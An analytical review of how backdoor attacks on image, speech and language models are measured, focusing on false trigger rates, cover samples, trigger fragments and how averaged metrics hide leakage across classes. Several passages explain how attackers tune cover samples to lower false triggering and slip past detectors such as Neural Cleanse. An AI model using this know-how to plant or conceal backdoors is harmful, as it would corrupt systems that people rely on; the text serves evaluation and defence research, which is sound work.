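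Under this definition, one leaking class is enough to count as damage. The definition uses the excess over clean confusion to decide whether there is damage but the raw rate to grade it, which can rank classes oddly. If the trigger raises one class's rate from 30% to 35% and another's from 1% to 20%, the first counts as more severely damaged, although its rate rose by only 5 points and the second's rose by 19.

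The definition also leaves "significantly" undefined, and whether an increase is significant depends on the number of test images. In each of classes 3 to 9 of the example, the trigger raises the number of images classified as the target from 10 to 50 out of 1,000. If the original ten are still classified as the target, 40 images have moved there and none has moved away, which is very unlikely to be chance. With only 100 test images per class, as in CIFAR-100, the same rates would mean one image without the trigger and five with it. Only four images would have moved, all toward the target. If moves in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight, so this would be weak evidence of a leak in that class. Pooling several classes would give stronger evidence about the average leak.

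Subtracting the clean rate does not remove hits that the trigger would also cause in an honestly trained model. Accounting for those hits requires comparing FTR with the rate in such a model, as Shen and colleagues do for ASR.

The raw rate and the excess measure different things, and neither can replace the other. An attacker can use the raw rate to estimate how often people in the wrong classes will be taken for the target while the trigger is present, while the excess measures how much of this the trigger causes. Readers can get both from a paper that reports the triggered and clean rates side by side.

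### One leaking class behind a low average

In the example, the FTR is 40% for class 2 and 5% for each of the other seven non-source classes, so the overall FTR of 9.4% is not close to the rate for any class. If class 2 is the colleague who resembles the administrator, the door's classifier will misidentify him as the CEO 40% of the time when he wears the odd glasses, and he could easily expose the backdoor.

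As the number of classes grows, one class with a high false-trigger rate has less effect on the average. Suppose a model has 100 classes, including one source and one target. If one of the other 98 has a false-trigger rate of 40% and the remaining 97 have rates of 5%, the mean is only 5.4%.

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from speech recognition, where individual speakers take the place of classes. The trigger is the natural voice of one chosen person. The model should write "I am hacked" whenever that person speaks and transcribe everyone else correctly. With the actress Judi Dench as the chosen speaker, Krčo and colleagues tested the largest of three Whisper models, OpenAI's speech recognisers, on 20 clips from each of 16 other people with the same accent. The backdoor fired on 22 of the 320 clips (6.9%), and all 22 came from two people. It fired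 on 55% of those two people's clips and on none of the 280 clips from the other 14.

A leak can also be spread across many speakers. For another actress, Naomi Watts, Krčo and colleagues tested a medium-sized Whisper model on the 16 people whose voices were most like hers. The false positive rate was 10.9%, or about 35 clips, from ten of the 16 people. This mean is higher than in the Dench test, but the ten affected speakers averaged only about 17%. The two patterns pose different risks to an attacker, and a reader can't tell them apart from the means alone.

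The Watts result also shows that the false positive rate depends heavily on who is in the test set. On a general sample of other speakers, the same attack on the same kind of model had a false positive rate of only 0.8%. Speakers with similar voices are worth testing for false triggers, although Krčo and colleagues found that similarity alone did not explain which people set off the backdoor. False triggering can also vary between image classes. In one group of Xiang and colleagues' models, with planes as the source class and cars as the target, birds and ships had the worst collateral damage. Planes, birds and ships often appear against sky or water, which may be part of the reason.

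The same problem arises when researchers average over test conditions. Zhao and colleagues report an average FTR of 3.92% for the misclassification attack on one detector, which is the mean of 0.78%, 0.00% and 10.99% from three videos. The videos differ in length, and weighting them by frame count gives about 3.1%. By either method, about nine tenths of the false triggers came from one video. Zhao and colleagues found that the false triggers in that video occurred when the umbrella was very close to a position that would have counted as valid.

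The rate reported for the worst class is usually too high, because it is the highest of many noisy measurements. Suppose all 98 non-source classes of a 100-class model leak at exactly 5%, and each has 100 test images. The highest measured rate would typically be about 11%. A paper can avoid this by giving the rate for every class. If it gives only the maximum, it should also state the number of images and preferably confirm the result on new images from that class.

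### Classes that supplied cover samples

FTR on new images from the classes that supplied cover samples measures how well the model generalizes from those samples. FTR on other classes measures whether the model has learned the broader rule that the trigger should change its prediction only on source images. Under the assumption in the table above, the example model has an FTR of 5% on the classes with cover samples and 40% on the one class without them.

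The distinction matters most when there are many classes, because an attacker may add cover samples for only a few of them. Testing only those covered classes could then make a backdoor look well contained even if the trigger worked on almost all the others. Xiang and colleagues poison only images from the source classes and add no cover samples, so the collateral damage they observe is in uncovered classes. Comparing their rates with those from an attack that covers every non-source class would be misleading, unless the aim is to measure the effect of the cover samples.

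Krčo and colleagues' results show how far two such tests can diverge. Their attack has no cover samples in the strict sense, because a voice cannot be separated from its speaker as a sticker can from a sign. The closest equivalent is a set of recordings of other people with normal transcripts, some of them from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. The backdoor was not trained on the other two collections below, FLEURS and VoxPopuli. The table gives the share of ordinary recordings on which two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts audio, produced the attacker's phrase.

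| Model | LibriSpeech (used in training) | FLEURS (not used) | VoxPopuli (not used) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 0.34% | 26.12% | 4.29% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 0.00% | 19.46% | 0.20% |

A test on LibriSpeech alone would have suggested that the backdoor almost never misfired, but the low rate on these familiar recordings did not carry over to FLEURS. Coverage does not fully explain the difference, since the rates on VoxPopuli were far lower than on FLEURS, and a medium-sized Whisper model with the same kind of backdoor had no false positives on either. Krčo and colleagues suspect that the text prompt given to the Qwen models dilutes the backdoor's effect, and that the attack partly overwrites what the models had learned earlier. When they tested for false positives among celebrity voices, they used different people from those in the training set.

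### The wrong trigger on the right class

All the rates so far concern the attacker's own trigger on images that it should not affect, as when a colleague puts on the odd glasses at the office door and the system identifies him as the CEO. A backdoor can also fire on a source image that carries a different trigger. This happens if the administrator puts on an ordinary pair of glasses and the system identifies her as the CEO.

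| True class of the image | No trigger | A wrong or partial trigger | The attacker's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Clean error | Wrong-trigger rate | Source ASR |
| Non-source | Clean error | Rarely tested | False trigger rate |

*LOTUS* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few attacks with published figures for both faults. It divides the images of the source class into groups, four in the paper's experiments, and gives each group its own trigger. The model should assign an image to the target class only if the image carries its own group's trigger and no other. "ASR-other" is the average rate at which the model assigns source images to the target class when they carry another group's trigger or a combination of triggers. "ASR-other-label" is the rate for images of other classes that carry the trigger of the group they would fall into. Only ASR-other-label is a false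 trigger rate in the sense used here.

| Dataset and network | Source ASR | Wrong trigger, source class (ASR-other) | Right trigger, other classes (ASR-other-label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 93.80% | 4.39% | 14.37% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 92.00% | 4.36% | 11.23% |
| CelebA, WideResNet | 92.33% | 6.87% | 19.67% |
| Restricted ImageNet, VGG16 | 93.52% | 3.11% | 12.22% |

In every row, the rate for other classes is at least two and a half times the rate for wrong triggers. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor fires on about one in 23 source images with a wrong trigger (4.39%), but on about one in seven images from other classes. Quoting only the 4.39% would make the attack look much more confined than it is.

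The 14.37% may be inflated, because Cheng and colleagues define the other classes as every class except the source, which, taken literally, includes the target. If they did include target images and those images kept their label, the rate for the eight CIFAR-10 classes that are neither source nor target would be only about 3.7%, and the gap between the two columns would vanish for that dataset. On CIFAR-100, the target class can account for only about one percentage point of the 11.23%. The rate for the remaining classes would still be 10.3%, more than twice the wrong-trigger rate of 4.36%.

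ASR-other is also an average of two very different rates. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues reported single wrong triggers and combinations separately. Four triggers can form 15 non-empty combinations, and each of the four groups has just one correct trigger, so there are 4 × 14 = 56 wrong pairings of group and trigger. Of these, 12 involve a single wrong trigger and 44 involve a combination. The success rates were 14.15% for single triggers and 0.02% for combinations, which gives

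(12 × 14.15 + 44 × 0.02) ÷ 56 ≈ 3.0%.

This agrees with the reported overall average of 3.04%. A single wrong trigger worked about one time in seven, and the average is low mainly because there are more combinations than single triggers.

Cheng and colleagues tried a simpler training method that taught the model to ignore single wrong triggers but not combinations of them. Single wrong triggers then activated the backdoor 18.95% of the time, and combinations did so 73.88% of the time. An evaluator who tested only single triggers would have missed most of the problem. The result of a wrong-trigger test therefore depends heavily on which wrong triggers it includes.

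An early form of the test appears in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, which calls the trigger a "key" and measures the "attack success rate with a wrong key". This rate should be 0%, and it was in every reported experiment. For a backdoor that responds to a certain pair of glasses, the wrong keys were other sunglasses and reading glasses. The result rules out a backdoor that fires for any glasses, but the test doesn't measure restriction to a source class, because the attack was meant to work on everybody. The face recogniser also distinguished between 1,283 people, with about 97.8% accuracy without poisoning. If its remaining errors were spread evenly, it would mistake fewer than two images in 100,000 for any particular wrong person, so one would expect a rate of 0% from a wrong key that the model ignores.

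### How "false triggered rate" acquired several meanings

Wrong triggers that resemble the right one are a harder test. *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) ran this test on language models and introduced the term "false triggered rate". One trigger was a sentence about watching a film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend, which an attacker adds to a review to make a sentiment classifier return the target label. Yang and colleagues added only parts of the sentence to reviews, since honest reviewers might well write those parts themselves.

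| Text added to the review | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| The full trigger sentence | 6.21% | 95.97% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 6.90% | 94.41% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 6.70% | 92.65% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 5.77% | 39.59% |

Two of the fragments trigger the backdoor almost as well as the full sentence does. The clean model's results show that the fragments themselves do not make a review look like the target class.

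Yang and colleagues first define the rate for a single fragment S of the trigger T. FTR(S) is the share of non-target inputs containing S that the model assigns to the target label. FTR(T) is the average of FTR(S) over all the fragments that people would use in real life. In practice, they choose five plausible fragments for each trigger sentence and insert each one into every non-target test input. Searching for inputs that already contain a fragment might find few, and would test different fragments on different texts. For the film reviews, the average over the five fragments was 63.85%.

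The attacks they examined were all-to-one, so every class except the target was a source class. False triggering could therefore happen only when an input carried the wrong trigger or none at all. A source-restricted backdoor can also fire when the correct trigger appears on an input from a non-source class, and the term "false trigger" now covers both faults.

Later language-model papers extended the term. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) stayed close to the original idea. Its backdoor should fire only if one trigger word appears in the instruction and another in the text to be processed. To teach the model this, the attackers add training examples that have only some of the trigger words, or have them in the wrong places, and keep the normal answers for these examples. Cover samples serve the same purpose for inputs from the wrong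 classes. On a set of emotional messages, the attack had an ASR of 100% and a false triggered rate below 2.06%.

By contrast, *MEGen* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) computes the false triggered rate as the ASR on clean input, which is how often the model produces the attacker's content without a trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) uses "false positive rate" for something similar, the share of 5,000 general-purpose queries that set off a backdoor meant to respond to certain words. The rate was between 0.8% and 1.2% for one-word triggers and at most 0.3% for longer ones.

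Papers can differ even on whether firing on part of a trigger is a fault. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) tests a backdoor whose trigger is "tell me seriously". The full phrase worked on 99.23% of film-review sentences, and "seriously" alone worked on 20.94%. The paper reports this under "robustness to partial triggers", where a higher figure is better for the attacker because the backdoor still works when part of the trigger is lost. Yang and colleagues would count the same 20.94% against the attack, since an innocent user might write "seriously".

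A low "false triggered rate" is evidence of source restriction only if the test put the attacker's full trigger on non-source inputs. Qiu and colleagues' measure uses only inputs without the trigger, so an all-to-one backdoor could score 0% on it.

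## How large is false triggering in practice, and what does it cost to reduce it?

When an attacker poisons images from one class and does nothing else, the trigger usually works on other classes too. In one experiment on traffic signs, it worked on about half of all non-source images. Cover samples can reduce the false trigger rate (FTR) to a few percent, but they also lower attack success by anywhere from two or three percentage points to more than twenty.

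### Poisoning one class without cover samples

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) ran an early experiment on false triggering with CIFAR-10 in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*. They added a trigger to 1,000 training images of cars, labelled them as trucks and mixed them with the 50,000 clean training images. One trigger changed four pixels, and another added a chessboard pattern, too faint to see, across the whole image. They trained 25 networks with each trigger.

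The attacks did well on the usual two measures. The triggers worked on an average of 97.8% and 97.4% of test cars, and clean accuracy was 91.3% and 91.2%, compared with 91.5% for networks trained without a backdoor. Xiang and colleagues then added the trigger to the 1,000 test images in each of the eight classes other than cars and trucks, and measured the fraction of each class that the network classified as trucks. They call this fraction the "class collateral damage rate". It is the FTR of a single class, and it correctly excludes the target class.

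This gave 200 rates for each trigger, eight from each of 25 networks. Xiang and colleagues plot the rates as histograms and give no average, but they report significant misclassification to the target in many of the networks. Ordinary confusion can't explain high rates, because the honest networks misclassified 8.5% of clean images, or less than 1% per wrong label if the errors are spread evenly.

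Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, show more clearly how high false triggering can be in the worst classes. They trained ten CIFAR-10 models, each with one randomly chosen source class and one target class, and measured the false-trigger rate on each of the other eight classes. Several of these 80 rates were above 80%, higher than the 78% ASR of the weakest intended attack they counted as successful.

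This leakage can make the backdoor easier to detect. *UMD* is a detection method that looks for at least two pairs of source and target class that respond to the same trigger. An attack on a single pair should escape it, but it caught eight of the ten. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to collateral damage, which they call "almost inevitable" and which creates extra pairs for the detector to find.

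The triggers in the 2020 experiment were nearly invisible, but Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020) warn in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* that visible objects, such as a tennis ball pasted into a photograph of a dog, can also cause false triggering. Tang and colleagues had already measured this with a visible box. They used GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and added 200 triggered images from one class, about 0.5% of the training data. Averaged over five repetitions, the trigger made the classifier assign 99.6% of source-class images to the target class, and 54.6% of images from all classes together.

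The second figure, which they call the global misclassification rate, includes both the source class and the target class. To get the FTR, both have to come out. If the 43 classes are equal in size, S of them are source classes, and triggered target images keep their label, then

FTR = (43 × global rate − S × source ASR − 100%) ÷ (42 − S).

With one source class, the FTR is (43 × 54.6 − 99.6 − 100) ÷ 41, or about 52%. This assumes that all classes are the same size, which can't be true of GTSRB because its 12,630 test images don't divide evenly by 43. But the FTR would still be between 50% and 54% if the source and target classes together made up anywhere from 1% to 10% of the test images.

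Tang and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned images, in two ways. They either took more images from the same class or took 200 from each of several classes. The same formula gives these rates:

| Poisoned images | Implied FTR, all from one class | Implied FTR, 200 from each of several classes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 52% | 52% (one class) |
| 400 | 55% | 67% (two classes) |
| 600 | 58% | 72% (three classes) |
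| 1,000 | 61% | 80% (five classes) |
| 2,000 | 66% | 95% (ten classes) |

Source ASR was between 98.6% and 99.7% throughout, so it does not reflect these differences. The number of classes matters more than the number of images. With 2,000 images from ten classes, the trigger works almost as well on the other 32 non-target classes as on the ten that the attacker chose, so the backdoor is effectively all-to-one.

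To explain why the trigger spreads to other classes, Xiang and colleagues suggested in *L-RED* that the network learns the trigger separately from the source class, but in the CIFAR-10 experiment they attributed the spread to classes that look like the source class. A test by Tang and colleagues suggests that neither explanation is enough alone. They put the trigger on random images that belonged to no class, and even the model with only 200 poisoned images classified 98.7% of these as the target, which resemblance to the source class can't explain. But only about half of other traffic signs with the trigger were classified as the target, so its effect isn't wholly independent of what else is in the picture. The network probably learns the trigger as evidence for the target class, whatever the source class, and the visible features of a real sign sometimes outweigh it.

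If a paper calls its attack source-specific only because the poisoned images came from one class, and reports ASR only for that class, its backdoor may well also work on half the other classes.

### What cover samples change

Tang and colleagues' TaCT attack adds cover samples. They kept the mislabelled images at 2% of the GTSRB training data, all from one source class, and varied the share of cover images from 0.1% to 1%. These are five of their ten settings:

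| Cover images, share of training data | Misclassification outside the source class | Source ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| 0.2% | 8.5% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| 0.4% | 6.0% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| 0.6% | 4.8% | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| 1.0% | 4.7% | 98.0% | 96.5% |

The first few cover images account for most of the reduction in FTR. The earlier experiment implies that poisoning 2% of the training data, about 800 images, from one class without cover samples would give an FTR of about 60%. Adding cover images equal to 0.1% of the training data, about 40 images, brought the rate down to 12.1%. Increasing the share of cover images beyond 0.6% made no further difference.

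Cover samples lowered source ASR by only two or three points. Without them, it was 99.7% for both 600 and 1,000 poisoned images. Within the sweep, it varied between 96.3% and 98.0% with no trend. A GTSRB class has 294 test images on average, which gives a sampling error of about one point at these rates, so the differences within the sweep mean little.

The 4.7% floor may come partly from how false triggers were scored. If "outside the source class" includes triggered target images that keep their label, the FTR would be about 2.4%, assuming classes of equal size. If "misclassification" means any wrong label, ordinary mistakes would make up much of the 4.7%, because the model gets 3.5% of clean images wrong. Under all of these interpretations, the FTR fell from over half to a few percent.

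The restriction also seems to carry over to classes without cover samples. When Tang and colleagues tested defences against TaCT, they took 400 cover images from two classes. If they did the same in this sweep, the network learned from those two classes to ignore the trigger on most of the other 39. That would be better for attackers than one might expect from the speech experiments, where a low false-triggering rate on familiar recordings did not always carry over to new ones.

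A low FTR also helps attackers avoid detection. Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches for a small pattern that makes a model give every image the same label, singled out the true target class in only 89 of 1,376 models with TaCT backdoors. Tang and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse finds a trigger more easily when the global misclassification rate is higher.

Later work treats this recipe as standard. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) takes cover samples from the classes that are neither sources nor targets, to make a hard test for detectors. It reports that this greatly reduces collateral damage and keeps source ASR high. It also gives two poisoning rates, one for all triggered training images and one for only the mislabelled ones. Without both rates, an attack with 2% mislabelled images and 1% cover images could be reported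 as poisoning either 2% or 3% of the data.

### When more cover samples weaken the attack

Cover samples had much greater drawbacks in an experiment on faces. In *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) hid a triggered picture inside an ordinary-looking photograph. The hidden picture appears only when the training software shrinks the photograph to the size the network needs. For a source-restricted version, they used sunglasses as the trigger and pictures of 60 public figures as the data. They hid 50 triggered images of one person in photographs of the target person and added 10 to 50 cover samples of other people in sunglasses.

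| Cover samples | Source ASR | Non-source ASR (FTR) | Accuracy on cover samples | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.2% | 1.7% | 94.2% | 95.6% |
| 20 | 84.2% | 1.1% | 94.4% | 95.5% |
| 30 | 80.1% | 0.8% | 95.1% | 95.5% |
| 50 | 75.8% | 0.6% | 95.5% | 95.6% |

Going from 10 to 50 cover samples lowered the FTR by 1.1 points and source ASR by 21.4 points. The drop in FTR amounts to only a few photographs. The test set has 1,202 images, or about 20 per person, so the 58 non-source people account for roughly 1,160. The FTR fell from 1.7%, or about 20 of those images, to 0.6%, or about seven.

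The source ASR is less certain because it is based on one person. A single model tested on 20 images could score 95% or 100% but not 97.2%, so the figures are probably averages over several models or include extra images. For one model and 20 images, the sampling error on a rate of 75.8% would be nearly ten points. The source ASR falls steadily across all four settings, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

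Wang and colleagues must have excluded triggered images of the target person when they calculated the false-trigger rate. If those images counted as false triggers, they alone would contribute about 1.7% (one person in 59), but the rate goes down to 0.6%.

Ten cover samples can show at most ten of the 58 non-source people. Even if the trigger never worked on those ten, the FTR for the other 48 would be 1.7% × 58 ÷ 48, or about 2.1%. So if the published rate covers all 58, the network learned to ignore the sunglasses even on non-source people who did not wear them in the training images. The table has no row for zero cover samples, so there is no way to tell how much leakage those ten images prevented.

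Adding cover samples reduced source ASR much less for TaCT than for the face attack. The ratio of cover samples to mislabelled images, which went up to one to two in the TaCT sweep and one to one in the face experiment, can't fully explain the difference. At two to five, which both experiments tried, source ASR was 97.2% for TaCT and 84.2% for the faces. The number of mislabelled images may also matter, since the face attack had only 50 and TaCT had about 800, and faces may be harder to tell apart than signs.

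In *CASSOCK*, Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off on CIFAR-10, though they plot the rates without giving the numbers. Source ASR and FTR both fell when they raised the cover share from 10% to 60% with the poisoned share fixed at 10%, and both rose when they raised the poisoned share with the cover share fixed at 10%. An attacker can therefore lower FTR or raise source ASR by changing the mix, and researchers who report only the better rate can choose the mix that gives the best value for that rate.

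### Improving both rates at once

Wang and colleagues designed the *CASSOCK* attacks to avoid this trade-off. They measure ASR on triggered images from source classes only, and a "false positive rate", which is the FTR, on triggered images from non-source classes. They report both rates and clean accuracy for every attack, which is clearer than most papers.

The baseline attack puts the same small square on poisoned images and cover samples. In the first improved attack, the square is nearly transparent on the poisoned images and opaque on the cover samples. The network learns to respond to even a faint trigger on a source image and not to respond to a strong one on other images. At test time the attacker uses the opaque square. Each figure below is an average over six runs with one source class, with the classes picked at random.

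| Dataset | Baseline source ASR | Baseline FTR | Improved source ASR | Improved FTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.18% | 5.6% | 99.12% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.84% | 13.7% | 95.28% | 1.5% |
| GTSRB | 93.44% | 15.1% | 95.92% | 2.3% |

Both rates improve on all three datasets, so the comparison doesn't depend on how the two rates are weighted. The baseline's 15.1% on GTSRB is far above the 4.7% that Tang and colleagues reported for the same dataset, and the two experiments differ in several design choices.

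On CIFAR-10, the improved attack's FTR of 1.5% leaves very little room for improvement. A clean version of this network misclassified 12.35% of images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, each label would get 1.4% of images, so the trigger may add almost nothing to the FTR. On GTSRB the same calculation gives 0.09%, so most of the 2.3% FTR is probably due to the trigger.

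The result also depends on the kind of trigger. With the same transparency method on CIFAR-10, a trigger that imitates a reflection in glass had a source ASR of 92.54% and an FTR of 5.6%, while a trigger that slightly warps the image had a source ASR of 94.71% and an FTR of 2.9%.

The number of test samples Wang and colleagues report is hard to reconcile with the size of the datasets. They write that they tested each model on 2,000 poisoned samples, 2,000 cover samples and 4,000 clean ones. With one source class, all 2,000 poisoned samples should come from that class, but CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test images per class, and GTSRB has 294 on average. Even with the training images included, an average GTSRB class has only about 1,200.

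The evaluation may have used some images more than once, perhaps with small changes, or the 2,000 may be a total over the six runs. For CIFAR-10, it could have included training images, in which case the rates would partly reflect what the network had memorised. Some of the poisoned samples may also have come from other classes, which would make "source ASR" the wrong name. The ranking of the attacks is probably reliable, because they presumably all went through the same test and a drop in FTR from 13.7% to 1.5% is too large to be sampling error. The exact values are less reliable, and the second decimal place in the ASR means little.

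The paper is also unclear about how many cover samples the attack needs. One passage describes taking as many cover samples as poisoned ones, which would be 250 on CIFAR-10. The step-by-step procedure instead takes a percentage of all images outside the source and target classes. At 5%, the attacker would have to insert 2,000 cover samples into the training data, eight times as many.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues set the FTR of both attacks to 0% and compared only source ASR. They used sunglasses as the trigger on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. The baseline worked on 48.7% of source images and the improved attack on 86.1%. This is a good way to compare attacks because neither can raise its source ASR by allowing more false triggering. It also shows how much a strict restriction can reduce source ASR, since the baseline failed on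 more than half of the source images.

A backdoor is harder to restrict when it has more source classes. When Wang and colleagues added source classes on GTSRB and CIFAR-10, source ASR and FTR both rose. They think the network then tends to learn a rule that ignores the class, which fits the rise from 52% to 95% in the experiment without cover samples. Putting several backdoors with different triggers into one model lowered source ASR and raised FTR. A larger network, ResNet50, did slightly better on both measures. These results also appear only as plots. They all suggest that the network has trouble learning the more complicated rule, especially as the number of exceptions grows.

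### Where do the firings land?

With a source ASR of 93.44% and an FTR of 15.1%, a triggered source image is about six times as likely to be classified as the target as a triggered non-source image. But GTSRB has one source class and 41 non-source classes, so even a fairly low FTR can produce many false triggers in total.

Suppose the trigger turns up equally often on every class except the target. With K classes, S of them sources, the share of firings that land on source images is

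S × source ASR ÷ (S × source ASR + (K − 1 − S) × FTR).

For the GTSRB baseline, the share of firings that are on the attacker's chosen source class is 93.44 ÷ (93.44 + 41 × 15.1), or 13%. For the improved attack, which has a success rate of 95.92% and a false-triggering rate of 2.3%, the share is 50%.

In screening for a rare disease, most positive results can be false even when the test is right about most patients and most healthy people, because there are so many more healthy people. Similarly, most backdoor activations can be false triggers when there are many more non-source images than source images.

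The next table compares this share with a simpler summary, source ASR minus FTR. The example model is the ten-class model from the earlier sections, and the last two rows come from the face experiment with 60 people.

| Model | Source ASR | FTR | Difference, in points | Share of firings on the source class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model, 10 classes | 95.0% | 9.4% | 85.6 | 56% |
| *CASSOCK* baseline, CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 13.7% | 79.1 | 46% |
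| *CASSOCK* improved, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 1.5% | 93.8 | 89% |
| *CASSOCK* baseline, GTSRB | 93.4% | 15.1% | 78.3 | 13% |
| *CASSOCK* improved, GTSRB | 95.9% | 2.3% | 93.6 | 50% |
| Faces, 10 cover samples | 97.2% | 1.7% | 95.5 | 50% |
| Faces, 50 cover samples | 75.8% | 0.6% | 75.2 | 69% |

The difference measures how well the network distinguishes source images from others when both carry the trigger. It is 0 for a perfect all-to-one backdoor and for a model that ignores the trigger, and 100 for a perfect source-restricted backdoor. It does not change with the number of classes, so the two baselines score about the same (79.1 and 78.3).

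The share of firings that come from source-class images measures how strongly a firing indicates that an image belongs to the source class. It depends heavily on the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, one source class and a source ASR of 95%, the FTR would have to be below 0.1% for most firings to come from source-class images. Measuring a rate that low would require thousands of non-source images.

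Which rate matters depends on who puts the trigger on the image. If the corrupt administrator wears the odd glasses to the door, the recogniser identifies her as the CEO with a probability equal to the source ASR. Neither the 13% nor what would have happened to her colleagues matters to her at that moment.

The situation is different when people wear the trigger by accident, because nearly all of them are then innocent. If ten innocent people each try the glasses once, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that the system misidentifies at least one of them as the CEO is 81% with an FTR of 15.1% and 21% with an FTR of 2.3%.

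The share also matters for a tester who has found a suspicious pattern and tries it on every class. With 100 images from each non-target class of GTSRB, the baseline would produce about 93 hits in the source class and 619 in the other classes combined. The source class would still stand out in a table of results by class, unless another class had nearly as many hits. If the tester pooled the results, they would see a 17% success rate and no sign that the backdoor was restricted to a source class.

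The assumption of equal frequency does a lot of work in these numbers. If a fraction p of triggered images come from the source class, the share of firings there is

p × source ASR ÷ (p × source ASR + (1 − p) × FTR).

For the GTSRB baseline, half of the firings occur on source-class images when p, the share of triggered images that come from the source class, is 14%. If the attacker uses the trigger often and accidents are rare, so that p is 50%, the share of firings on source-class images rises to 86%. Researchers can't know p for a model in use, but they can publish the attack success rate, the false triggering rate and the number of classes so that readers can put in their own value.

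The ranking of the two face models depends on which summary is used. The model with 10 cover samples is better by the difference (95.5 against 75.2), but the one with 50 is better by the share (69% against 50%). An attacker who expects to use the trigger once, in person, would want 10 cover samples. An attacker who expects many other people to wear similar sunglasses might use 50 and accept failing a quarter of the time, because the extra cover samples cut accidental firings by almost two thirds.

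## Why should clean accuracy be reported class by class?

A backdoor also has to leave the model working normally when the trigger is absent. Most papers check this with one number, the clean accuracy over all classes. But a source-restricted backdoor may lower accuracy in only one or two classes, which barely changes an average over many. If a face recogniser for 100 people could no longer recognise the administrator without the trigger glasses, its overall accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point.

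### Harm to the source and target classes

The training data contains source-class images under two labels, their own and the target's, and only the trigger distinguishes them. The group labelled as the target can be large. GTSRB has 39,209 training images in 43 classes, according to *ConFoc* (2020), a paper on removing backdoors, so an average class has about 912. Tang and colleagues' TaCT attack used about 800 mislabelled images. If their source class was of average size, nearly as many of its images were labelled as the target as were labelled correctly. A network that doesn't detect the trigger reliably may then classify some clean source images as the target too. Cover samples don't correct this, because none of them come from the source class.

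Clean accuracy on the target class can fall as well. Gu and colleagues reported clean accuracy by class for their stop-sign attack and compared it with that of a network trained without a backdoor. They tested three stickers as triggers and trained a separate network for each.

| Clean test signs | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb picture | Flower picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop (source) | 89.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
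| Speed limit (target) | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Warning | 91.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Reported average | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |

Accuracy on the source class hardly changed, but accuracy on the target class fell by between 3.6 and 12 points. One possible reason is that many of the training signs labelled "speed limit" carried a sticker, so the network learned to use the sticker as evidence for that label and had lower confidence on bare speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues did not test this, and they trained only one network per sticker, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain. They judged the backdoored networks' average accuracy comparable to the honest network's and concluded that the backdoored networks would pass a customer's validation test. A customer who checked speed-limit signs separately might have rejected the network trained with the bomb sticker.

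With the flower trigger, average accuracy rose by 0.2 points even though accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, fell by 3.6 points. The four reported averages fit a test set with about 30% stop signs, 22% speed-limit signs and 47% warning signs. With those shares, the drop on speed-limit signs lowered the average by 0.8 points, while a 2.1-point gain on warning signs raised it by 1.0.

### How much an average can hide

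Let R(c) be the change in the accuracy of class c, and w(c) that class's share of the test images. Then

change in overall accuracy = Σ w(c) × R(c).

If one of K equal-sized classes loses δ points of accuracy and the rest stay the same, overall accuracy falls by δ/K. The last column of the next table gives the largest loss possible in a single class when overall accuracy falls by half a point and no class improves.

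| Number of classes | Overall fall when one class loses 20 points | Largest possible loss in one class behind an overall fall of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 points | 5 points |
| 43 | 0.47 points | 21.5 points |
| 100 | 0.2 points | 50 points |
| 200 | 0.1 points | 100 points |

Gains in other classes can completely hide one class's loss in the overall accuracy. With ten classes, the other nine would each have to gain 2.2 points to cancel a 20-point loss. With 43 classes, the others would each have to gain less than half a point.

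Overall accuracy is a poor measure of harm to the source class in the GTSRB experiments. Tang and colleagues' clean accuracy varied by 0.7 points between settings with different numbers of cover samples, and a 20-point loss in one class of average size would change the overall figure by less than that. *CASSOCK*, by Wang and colleagues, also reports clean accuracy only for all classes together. Neither paper's overall figure is enough to rule out serious harm to the source class.

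### Source-class accuracy in T-Backdoor

*T-Backdoor*, the study of spiking neural networks with three source classes, is one of the few papers to report clean accuracy on the source classes. Spiking networks compute with brief pulses spread over time, and their input here is a recording divided into frames. The triggers change only the recording's timing. "Latency" delays it by repeating the first frame, "rate" plays it at a different speed, and "jitter" swaps pairs of frames.

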